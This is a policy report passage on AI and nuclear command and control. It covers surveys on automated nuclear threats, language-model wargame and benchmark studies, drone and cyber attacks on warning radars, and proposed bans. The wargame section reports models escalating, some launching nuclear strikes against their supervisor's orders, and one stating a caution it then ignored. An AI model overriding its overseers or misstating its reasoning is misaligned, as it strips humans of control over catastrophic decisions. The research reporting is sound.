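Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could make an aggressor's nuclear threats more believable. They surveyed about 1,860 people in two samples of the British public, and 117 members of the UK Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected such a response.

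In the first public sample, people thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated, and they rated the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference in either, but their support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

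These results come from a survey about an imaginary crisis, and the effects on the legislators were small by some measures. They still give some support to the worry that a state could gain by giving up control. Schwartz and Horowitz propose international limits on AI in nuclear command as one response. A promise of human control would then both guard against mistakes and rule out a form of blackmail.

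### Language models in simulated crises

No state is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. But these models may write the summaries and options that officials judge, so it matters what the models tend to recommend and how consistent they are.

In a 2024 study, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and their co-authors put language models in charge of invented countries. Each model wrote a short explanation before choosing its actions for the day, and another model described the consequences. Some runs began peacefully, while others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. Summarizing the study in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. They add that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and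 found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

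Payne's paper reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. It gives the same figure for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear threats. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

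The rules of the game probably account for much of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. The models therefore had a strong incentive to escalate. To represent accidents, the game also randomly replaced some choices with more extreme ones. These replacements produced two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

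The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend to a real government. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour between games is more informative, since the basic rules stayed the same. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Payne cannot fully isolate the deadline's effect, because the two sets of games also had different scenarios. But officials have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, so a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may not be restrained when they need it.

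The models also made serious mistakes when predicting what their opponents would do. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered this use of AI especially risky. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make another threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war on that turn. In another game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated sharply on the same turn. The caveat had no visible effect on Claude's choice, but an official who read it might take it as a sign of careful judgment.

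### Different answers to the same question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used a simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). They gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 expert-written scenarios and asked what a particular country should do. About half the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict in which the country could take no military action, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

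In these crisis scenarios, the share of answers involving nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never chose it.

This looks very different from Payne's result, partly because it counts single answers while Payne's counts whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use at least once. The incentive to escalate and each side's reactions to the other probably explain much of the remaining difference.

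The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that lets answers vary. A stricter setting would probably produce more agreement, which would make the model look more certain without improving its advice. An official who asks once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell that asking again might produce the opposite.

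Changing the country also changed the answers. Nuclear options made up an average of 31 per cent of the models' answers when the country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes referred to them. About a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed in detail mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points, though five of the eight models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned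 in Japanese than in English.

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or negotiating in private. In a small sample of the crisis questions, the researchers let models reject all the listed options, and the models did so 19 per cent of the time. The benchmark also has no answers from human experts for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier wargame, which had no nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

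All these results describe particular versions of general-purpose models, which developers replace every few months. A military system with its own instructions and data might behave better or worse. The biggest gap in the evidence is that the studies of people used simple identification tasks, and the studies of language models had no human participants. An experiment in which trained officers judged a model's advice under a crisis deadline would give much better evidence of whether human control works.

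### What an agreement could ask for

The case for independent warning sources is the strongest because it rests on arithmetic and doesn't depend on how well people behave in a crisis. States could promise not to launch nuclear weapons or raise their readiness unless a second type of sensor confirms the warning. The promise should also require that the two sources share no software that could cause the same error in both. Engineers could check this by feeding false data into one source and seeing whether the other also raises an alarm.

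States should test officers and software together. They could insert both false alarms and simulated attacks into exercises, and record how often officers accept the false alarms and dismiss warnings of the simulated attacks. Exercises with only false alarms would teach officers to reject every warning. For language models, the benchmark suggests asking each question several times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and showing officials how much the answers differ. States could exchange their testing methods while keeping the results secret.

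The evidence that training helps is promising but limited. The cadets did better than the public, and many governments have endorsed the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which calls for training that reduces automation bias. But if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, a short introduction might not be enough and could even make matters worse. Training also can't make up for bad procedures. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if individual officers show no bias.

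Officers could also record their own view of the raw data before they see the software's label, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would make disagreement easier to notice, but it would take time, so it may suit the assessment of a developing crisis better than the first minutes of a missile warning.

More time would make most of these measures work better, and it matters most for checking an alarm with a second sensor. In the example with invented numbers, waiting for radar to check a satellite's report would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1 per cent to 91 per cent if the radar detected missiles, or lower it to 1 in 10,000 if it detected none. No amount of training could get as much information from the first alarm. But a state could safely wait only if its forces and command systems could survive an attack.

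## Why are attacks on NC3 dangerous?

An attack on NC3 can leave a state with all its nuclear weapons intact but unsure whether it could still use them. Its leaders may then decide that waiting is too risky, even if the attacker never meant to start a nuclear war. Scholars call this inadvertent escalation, and they worried about it long before AI. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on the subject.

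### How a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use

The most direct danger is that an attack makes leaders expect to lose their ability to retaliate. If an enemy has destroyed some of the transmitters that reach their submarines, leaders may want to send a launch order while the others still work. Strategists call this pressure crisis instability.

Damage to NC3 also removes evidence that could expose a false alarm. A country that has lost a radar can't use it to check a satellite's report. After Ukraine attacked two Russian warning radars, James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, argued in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) that the whole world should want Russia's warning system to be reliable and Russia to trust it. Otherwise, Russia might launch a large nuclear attack because of a false or misread warning.

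Leaders may also misjudge the attacker's purpose. A state planning a nuclear first strike would want to disable its victim's sensors and communications, so a conventional attack on these systems can look like the start of a nuclear one. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning". Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". Some states plan to reduce the harm they would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles on the ground or intercepting them in flight, which requires working sensors and communications. If an enemy is degrading these, leaders may feel pressure to act before they lose the option.

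These pressures could also lead to steps short of a launch. In 2024 Acton thought that if Russia feared for its command system, it might make more nuclear threats or put its forces on higher alert. That could deter further attacks, but forces on higher alert can launch sooner in response to a false alarm.

### Entanglement and espionage

An attacker can create these dangers by accident because nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, satellites, bases or networks, an overlap called entanglement. A Carnegie Endowment study by Russian and Chinese experts uses the term more broadly, to include missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead and the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces.

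*For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) describes "incidental attacks", in which a state strikes a system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, intending only to weaken its enemy's conventional forces, but damages nuclear command as well. The early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England is a possible target. In 2019 Acton considered it the only American early-warning radar likely to be much use against conventional ballistic missiles. Russia would therefore have a reason to attack it in a conventional war, even though the radar is also used to detect nuclear attacks.

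Acton thinks the risk is growing for several reasons. China, Russia and the United States all have conventional war plans that include attacks on such systems. The American nuclear command system increasingly depends on shared equipment, and cost-cutting since the Cold War has left it with fewer backups. New weapons can also turn a purely nuclear system into a conventional target. If the United States deployed conventional hypersonic gliders, which are largely invisible to Russia's warning radars, early-warning satellites would probably be Russia's best way to detect their launch. American commanders would then have a new reason to attack those satellites.

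Spying on a computer network can look like an attack. A spy and a saboteur both have to break into the network, learn how it works and install hidden software that lets them return. The same software may allow an intruder to copy data, delete it or shut the system down. Engineers who find an intruder in a warning network may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival is watching the system or preparing to disable it. They may also have to take part of the network offline to remove the intruder, which would make it harder for the state to detect an attack during a crisis.

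### A simple model of the decision to launch

Suppose a warning arrives and a leader must either launch immediately or wait. Let p be the chance, in the leader's opinion, that the attack is real. R is the cost of waiting if it is real, mainly the weapons and communications that the enemy would destroy. W is the cost of launching in error. The leader launches early if:

p × R > (1 − p) × W

The leader therefore launches if p is above this threshold:

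W ÷ (W + R)

If W is 99 and R is 1, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, so the leader launches only if at least 99 per cent sure that the attack is real. Damage to NC3 raises R, because forces that survive the attack may never receive an order to retaliate. If R rises to 11, the threshold falls to 99 ÷ 110, or 90 per cent.

The damage can also raise p. In the earlier example of a crisis, a single satellite alarm put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. If a working radar then detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. If an enemy had destroyed the radar, the chance would stay at 50 per cent, or rise if the leader treated the loss of the radar as evidence of an attack. The table shows the size of this effect.

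| After one satellite alarm in a crisis | Believed chance of a real attack | Decision if R = 1 (threshold 99%) | Decision if R = 11 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar works and sees nothing | 1% | Wait | Wait |
| The radar is gone, and the leader thinks this says nothing about a nuclear attack | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| The radar is gone, and the leader thinks this is twice as likely if a nuclear attack is coming | 67% | Wait | Wait |
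| The radar is gone, and the leader thinks this is ten times as likely if a nuclear attack is coming | 91% | Wait | Launch |

In the last row, the leader launches after one alarm that may well be false. The leader would have waited if R had stayed at 1, or if the radar had still worked and detected nothing. The table also supports what Acton calls the simplest remedy, teaching armed forces that a rival may attack shared systems for purely conventional reasons. A leader who knew this would be less likely to treat the loss of a radar as a sign of nuclear attack.

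The model depends on W and R, which nobody can measure. A leader who thought that starting a nuclear war by mistake was a million times worse than losing some weapons would almost never launch early. The model also leaves out other options, such as moving forces out of danger or telephoning the rival. Damage might even lower p, since officers who know that a system is faulty may trust its alarms less. And the model covers only launch on warning, so it doesn't describe a leader who uses a nuclear weapon to punish an attack on NC3 or to stop further ones.

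### What AI and uncrewed systems change

Armed forces can attack NC3 without AI, and cruise missiles have been able to destroy radars for decades. AI and uncrewed systems make such attacks cheaper and allow more states to carry them out.

The small drones that Ukraine used against Russian bombers in 2025 cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ukraine launched 117 of them, for a total of at most about $117,000. The trucks and smuggling would have added to that, and the operation took 18 months to plan.

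AI can also reduce the number of drones needed to hit a target. Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last 100 to 1,000 metres hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, up from 10 to 20 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that one or two such drones can often do the work of eight or nine. Both articles draw on the same CSIS study. A heavily defended radar might be harder to hit, but an attacker with a fixed supply of drones could still threaten several times as many sites. Self-steering drones also don't need a steady radio link, so jamming is less effective against them.

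Drones launched close to their targets can shorten warning time, even though they are usually slower than missiles, and software could coordinate strikes on many sites at once. The victim would then have little time to switch to backups or ask a rival what was happening. Ukraine needed human pilots for a similar attack in 2025, but AI might eventually allow an attacker to carry one out with very few people.

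It can also be hard to find out who is responsible for an attack. On the night of 1 November 2026, hackers sent false alerts through Ukraine's air-raid app, including one about a nuclear threat to the whole country. A few hours later, a Russian government app warned of incoming nuclear warheads (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks*). The next day, it wasn't clear who had done it or whether the two attacks were connected (Averre, 2026, *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred*).

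These civilian apps were not part of NC3, and there is no evidence that the hackers used AI. Other official warning systems still worked, and Ukraine's air force quickly denied the radiation threat. But several unofficial services automatically copied the false Ukrainian alerts, so people who checked a second service may have seen the same error. Military sensors that share software can likewise show the same error.

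Su and colleagues argue that AI-enabled conventional weapons also give states with limited technology, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger enemy's forces. A nuclear-armed state might then have to work out whether a small country had acted alone or on behalf of a nuclear-armed ally.

Defenders can use AI too. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) recommends that the United States invest in AI for cyber and space defence, partly because systems that are harder to disable are less tempting targets. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

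### What nuclear doctrines threaten

Several states have said they might answer a conventional attack on NC3 with nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine of November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, lists conditions that make nuclear use possible, including an attack on critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This condition was also in the 2020 doctrine, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*, so it already applied when Ukraine attacked the radars.

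The 2024 text added a condition that allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off on a massive scale and crossed its border. It also treats aggression against Russia by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part or provides support. Ukraine, which the United States, Britain and France support, is the obvious case. The listed conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it, and the president makes the decision.

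The United States made a similar threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, the review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". In a Carnegie Endowment (2018) commentary, Acton wrote that the United States had apparently never made this threat explicitly before. He argued that the threat was not credible because a nuclear response to such attacks would be "utterly disproportionate".

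The threat probably still stands. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the administration would not hold a new posture review and called the first Trump administration's declared policy "very good" (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August Admiral Correll of Strategic Command said the policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026).

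North Korea has gone furthest. Its 2022 law requires an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. American and South Korean forces have practised strikes on the North Korean leadership.

These threats may discourage attacks, but their vague wording makes it hard for an attacker to know what would trigger a response. Recent wars give some idea of how governments respond when attacks happen anyway.

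### Russia's warning radars, May 2024

On 22 May 2024 Ukraine launched drones at the Armavir radar station in southern Russia, which is designed to detect ballistic missiles coming from the south. A few days later Ukraine attacked a similar radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* described the Armavir strike as apparently the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defences.

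Satellite images showed damage to at least one of Armavir's two radars. At Orsk they showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar itself (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). There is no public evidence that AI guided the drones. The radars are large buildings that don't move, so a drone could have reached them using coordinates alone.

A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This was partly plausible for the Armavir radar, which Acton calculated could detect ballistic missiles over a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, where Ukraine was using American-supplied missiles. The Orsk radar was too far away and faced the wrong way. The attack on Armavir may therefore have been incidental, but the attack on Orsk can't be explained that way.

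Russia said little at first. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" and blamed the United States for not preventing the attacks. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, had already suggested that Washington might have known about the operations or even directed them. American officials in fact complained to Ukraine and warned that damage to the radars could harm stability between the United States and Russia. Acton saw this suspicion as a serious danger because it might lead Russia to conclude that the United States was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Acton thought the damage probably had little effect on Russia's early warning, because the system has some redundancy, but that Moscow couldn't be sure Ukraine would stop at two radars.

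### Russia's bombers, June 2025

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spider's Web. It had smuggled drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of their cargo, parked near the bases. The cabins' roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

The attack mainly targeted bombers, which are nuclear forces and not part of NC3. It also targeted A-50 radar aircraft, which direct air operations. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives a more likely toll of seven of Russia's roughly 52 Tu-95MS strategic bombers (about 13 per cent), four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane.

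Accounts differ on AI's role in the attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written within days of the attack, reports that the drones "independently located and struck targets". The other CSIS analysis describes pilots controlling the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, with autopilot software keeping them stable when the signal lagged. It found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. Videos of the attack support the second account. Winberg's *We Have the Technology* describes footage of planned flight routes and of pilots steering drones into aircraft, and CEPA found no direct evidence that AI guided the drones in their final approach.

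The National Security Journal quoted the SBU as saying that it had combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms" with manual control. Its planners reportedly trained image-recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. AI may have helped pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but people probably chose which aircraft to attack.

Moscow's public reaction was again restrained. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

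Experts disagree about whether the attack met the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's doctrine. CSIS considered that it did, because the bombers belong to the nuclear forces. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear arsenal, rejected the idea that the doctrine could justify nuclear use. He pointed out that retaliation depends on land-based and submarine missiles, while bombers play at best a supporting role. His reading fits the text better, since losing seven bombers would hardly disrupt a nuclear response. The condition about massive air attacks doesn't fit either, because it requires the weapons to cross Russia's border and these drones took off inside the country.

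Ukraine has since attacked sites more closely linked to nuclear command. In June 2026 its drones struck space communications centres at Dubna and Vladimir and a General Staff communications hub. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Striking satellite control centres* (2026), the sites belong to a network inherited from the Soviet Union, parts of which have supported command of Russia's nuclear forces. It is unclear whether these sites do so now. The strikes slowed orders between headquarters but didn't stop them, because Russia could reroute communications through other stations.

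Another strike, at Taganrog, destroyed two Tu-142 aircraft, according to Komersant's *One Year After “The Web”*. One version of the Tu-142 relays orders to nuclear-armed submarines, and Russia has only ten aircraft of that version. Another version hunts submarines, and it isn't clear which Ukraine hit.

### India's strikes on Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in May 2025. The Arms Control Association states that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the fighting, but it doesn't name the target. The statement appears in a passage about autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting.

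It was probably Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which India struck with missiles on 10 May. Pakistan's air force uses the base for transport and refuelling aircraft, so India had a conventional reason to attack it. But it is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Satellite images showed damage to vehicles and buildings on the base, but there is no public evidence of damage to the headquarters. India's air force denied rumours that it had also struck the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may store nuclear weapons.

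The case is weak evidence about AI. India seems to have used cruise missiles, which can fly to a fixed location without AI, and no public evidence shows that AI chose the target. The missiles' speed probably mattered more. They would have reached Rawalpindi within minutes, leaving Pakistani officers very little time to judge what the missiles carried or exactly where they would land.

Pakistan retaliated with conventional strikes on Indian bases. Its armed forces also announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. If the announcement was a nuclear signal, it was a mild one. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

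### Why did none of these attacks lead to nuclear use?

In terms of the model, R hardly changed. Russia lost part of one radar station and some bombers, but its missiles and submarines could still retaliate, and it had other ways to communicate with them. Pakistan's nuclear command seems to have suffered no damage.

The chance that Russia and Pakistan assigned to a nuclear attack, p, probably stayed low too. No public report suggests that their sensors showed a nuclear launch during these attacks. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could only have seen the strikes as preparation for a nuclear attack if it believed the United States was behind them. Some Russian officials hinted at this, but Russia's behaviour suggests that its leaders didn't expect an American strike. Pakistan could not rule out a nuclear attack so easily, but nuclear retaliation for a damaged air base would have invited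 a nuclear response from India.

Ukraine may have reduced the danger by holding back. Podvig thought that it had tried to hit only bombers that Russia was using against it, and that the United States had probably warned it after 2024 to be careful with certain targets. But he also mentioned reports that a truck full of drones caught fire on its way to Ukrainka, a major strategic bomber base in the Russian Far East, so Ukraine may have planned to do more damage than it did.

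Russia may also have found it hard to claim that its bombers were off limits. Oleksii Izhak of Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies argues in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's nuclear shield is cracking* (2025) that Russia made them legitimate targets by using them in a conventional war. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary concludes that, in practice, attacking Russia's strategic aviation "no longer carries the risk" of nuclear retaliation.

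Three attacks on NC3 without nuclear use are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each attack had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would have been a 73 per cent chance that none of the three led to it. The actual risk was probably much lower, but the outcomes alone can't prove that. The attacks were also limited, and two of the three came from a country without nuclear weapons. In a war between the United States and Russia or China, either side could damage many shared systems at once, and the victim would have good reason to fear that nuclear missiles might follow.

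Governments may still conclude from these cases that such attacks are safe. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Russia had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, and that Ukraine attacked them anyway. Repeated attacks could also use up the backups that have limited the damage so far. Russia can still use mobile satellite stations and those in Siberia and abroad. But its industry no longer mass-produces the rotating mounts for its large antennas, so repairs depend on a shrinking stock of Soviet spare parts.

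## Could states ban attacks on NC3 by AI or uncrewed systems?

International law already gives NC3 some protection. In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (2026), Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, explains that the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Bombing a warning radar in peacetime would clearly break that rule. Once a war has begun, the protection mostly disappears, because the law of armed conflict allows attacks on military targets. No treaty mentions NC3 by name, and Crawford finds no specific rule against targeting a state's communications systems. The law on hacking is unclear even in peacetime. A ban would therefore add the most protection in wartime and against hacking, where states would be most reluctant to accept it.

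### Which targets?

A narrow ban could protect only equipment used solely for nuclear operations, such as the underground centres from which crews launch land-based missiles. It would leave out the satellites and radars that also support conventional forces, which an enemy is most likely to attack for conventional reasons, so it would do little to prevent accidental escalation. A ban on attacking everything that nuclear forces rely on would also protect much of the equipment a state uses to fight a conventional war.

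In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, focuses on AI as a target and suggests that the United States and China explore a promise not to hack the AI systems in each other's NC3 or poison their data. This would address a real weakness, since a poisoned model could give a false warning of attack. But the promise would not protect an old radar without AI, and a state trying to comply would have to know which of its rival's systems contained AI. Jiang also wants the two countries to work out how to recognise shared network nodes whose loss could cause a misunderstanding, and to avoid attacking them.

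Crawford's draft code of conduct would protect people as well as equipment. Six of its 15 rules restate existing law, and the other nine recommend good practice. Under Rule 11, the national high command of a nuclear-armed state should not be subject to attack. The rule also covers "national technical means", the treaty term for the satellites and other equipment a state uses to check a rival's compliance, although Crawford's commentary seems to use the term for communications and intelligence more generally. Under Rule 12, states should not attack NC3 in reprisal for something else. Protecting leaders could matter as much as protecting radars, because a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders has a reason to let junior officers launch without them.

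### Which means?

A ban on attacks "by AI" could cover only those that AI carries out autonomously, or any attack that involves AI. Jiang proposed a second rule in September 2026 in *Advancing human control of military AI*, a joint American and Chinese commentary published by Brookings. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), the rule would stop AI from "autonomously attacking nuclear command systems". A state could comply by having an officer approve the attack and leaving the rest to software. A rule against any use of AI would be too broad. Programmers now use AI to write much of their code, so the rule would cover a great deal of malware, and the victim could rarely tell whether AI had played a part.

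Automated defences could also lead a state to break the ban without anyone ordering it, if a defensive response reached a nuclear network. In Jiang's example, one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity on its own, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. The drafters could address this risk by requiring automated defences to act only inside the defender's own networks.

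The most detailed text on AI attacks is the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It grew out of a three-year dialogue among experts from the P5. Under "Prohibition on Offensive AI Capacities", states would promise not to develop, deploy or use "AI applications in NC3 systems" that are meant to harm, disrupt or break into other parties' nuclear capabilities. Four further points would forbid using AI to manipulate data about the readiness of nuclear forces, spreading poisoned datasets, making cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communication channels, and building AI that might start pre-emptive strikes by itself.

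Taken literally, the main sentence restricts only AI that is part of an NC3 system, so it would not cover malware that an intelligence agency runs from its own computers. The separate point about cyberattacks, which applies whether or not the attacker uses AI, closes most of that gap. The word "develop" is harder to defend, because software that a state uses to find flaws in a rival's network can also find them in its own. A state could therefore break the promise, or seem to, by testing its own security. The text also doesn't mention drones, and the only physical attacks it covers are pre-emptive strikes that AI starts by itself.

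Proposals about uncrewed systems have mostly come from a separate debate about accidents at sea and in the air. CNAS (2024) recommended that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed systems, define possible exclusion zones for armed ones, keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed systems, and create a way to signal that an operator has lost control of one. Negotiators could adapt the exclusion zones to NC3 by keeping armed drones a set distance from large warning radars. A drone that entered the zone would breach the agreement before it had damaged anything, and a signal that its operator had lost control might stop the other side from treating its entry as an attack.

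### Damage, interference or intrusion?

A ban on physically damaging NC3 would be the easiest to apply, because satellites can photograph a burnt radar. But an attacker can disable a warning system without breaking it. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to destroy Iranian centrifuges. The virus also showed the plant's operators false, normal-looking readings. A similar program in a warning centre could show an empty sky during an attack. To prevent this, as well as jamming, a ban would have to cover interference as well as damage.

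Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, went further in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a 2014 paper for CNAS. He argued that hidden weaknesses in computers were making it less certain that nuclear forces would work as planned, which made China, Russia and the United States all less secure. He therefore proposed that the three agree to refrain from cyber intrusions into one another's nuclear command, control and warning systems. Entering a network would breach the agreement even if the intruder only copied files.

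Under Danzig's rule, states would not have to tell a spy from a saboteur, which may be impossible in the time available. But the rule would end a kind of spying that states value highly. Acton points out that hackers may be able to learn things that satellites can't, such as where mobile missiles are at every moment, and that nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to watch each other's forces during a crisis even if they plan no attack. Some of this spying may be calming, since a government has less to fear when it can see that its rival isn't readying its missiles. States would probably accept the rule only if they feared their rival's hacking more than they valued their own.

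### In peace or in war?

The ban could apply only in peacetime, at all times, or until someone uses a nuclear weapon. Crawford's rules explicitly cover states at war. A peacetime ban would be weaker, but states that obeyed it would still have fewer ways to launch cyberattacks on their rivals' command networks in war. Acton notes that attackers often plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant for a future conflict.

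The table compares the proposals by asking whether each would forbid a drone strike on a radar and spying on a command network.

| Proposal | Main prohibition | A drone strike on a radar | Spying on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig (2014) | Cyber intrusion into command and warning systems | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | Harmful AI and cyberattacks on NC3 | Only if AI starts it as a pre-emptive strike | Yes, if AI gains the access |
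| Crawford (2026) | Attacks on high command; reprisals against NC3 | Possibly, and clearly in reprisal | Unclear |
| Jiang (May 2026) | Attacks on AI inside NC3 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jiang (September 2026) | Autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command | Only if the drone acts autonomously | Probably not |

None of these proposals has become policy. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues 2021), a joint report by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, is the most thorough preparatory work. American and Chinese teams worked on it for four years, consulted former and serving officials, and agreed on every word in both languages. It explored steps that the two governments could take separately or together to reduce cyber threats to nuclear command. Jiang reports that the two countries never included its points in any agreed policy.

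The report explains part of the reason. American officials saw little point in talks unless China admitted that it had offensive cyber weapons and was willing to discuss their use. Chinese officials wanted the United States to admit first that its cyber forces were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate. China also held that trust had to come before agreement on specific disputes, while the United States held the opposite. Perkovich and Levite, who co-wrote the report, argued in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) that neither country needed to wait for the other before acting. For instance, a government could order its hackers to stay out of nuclear networks. That would lower the risk of an accident, but it wouldn't reassure a rival that didn't know about the order or didn't believe it.

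### What earlier agreements prohibited

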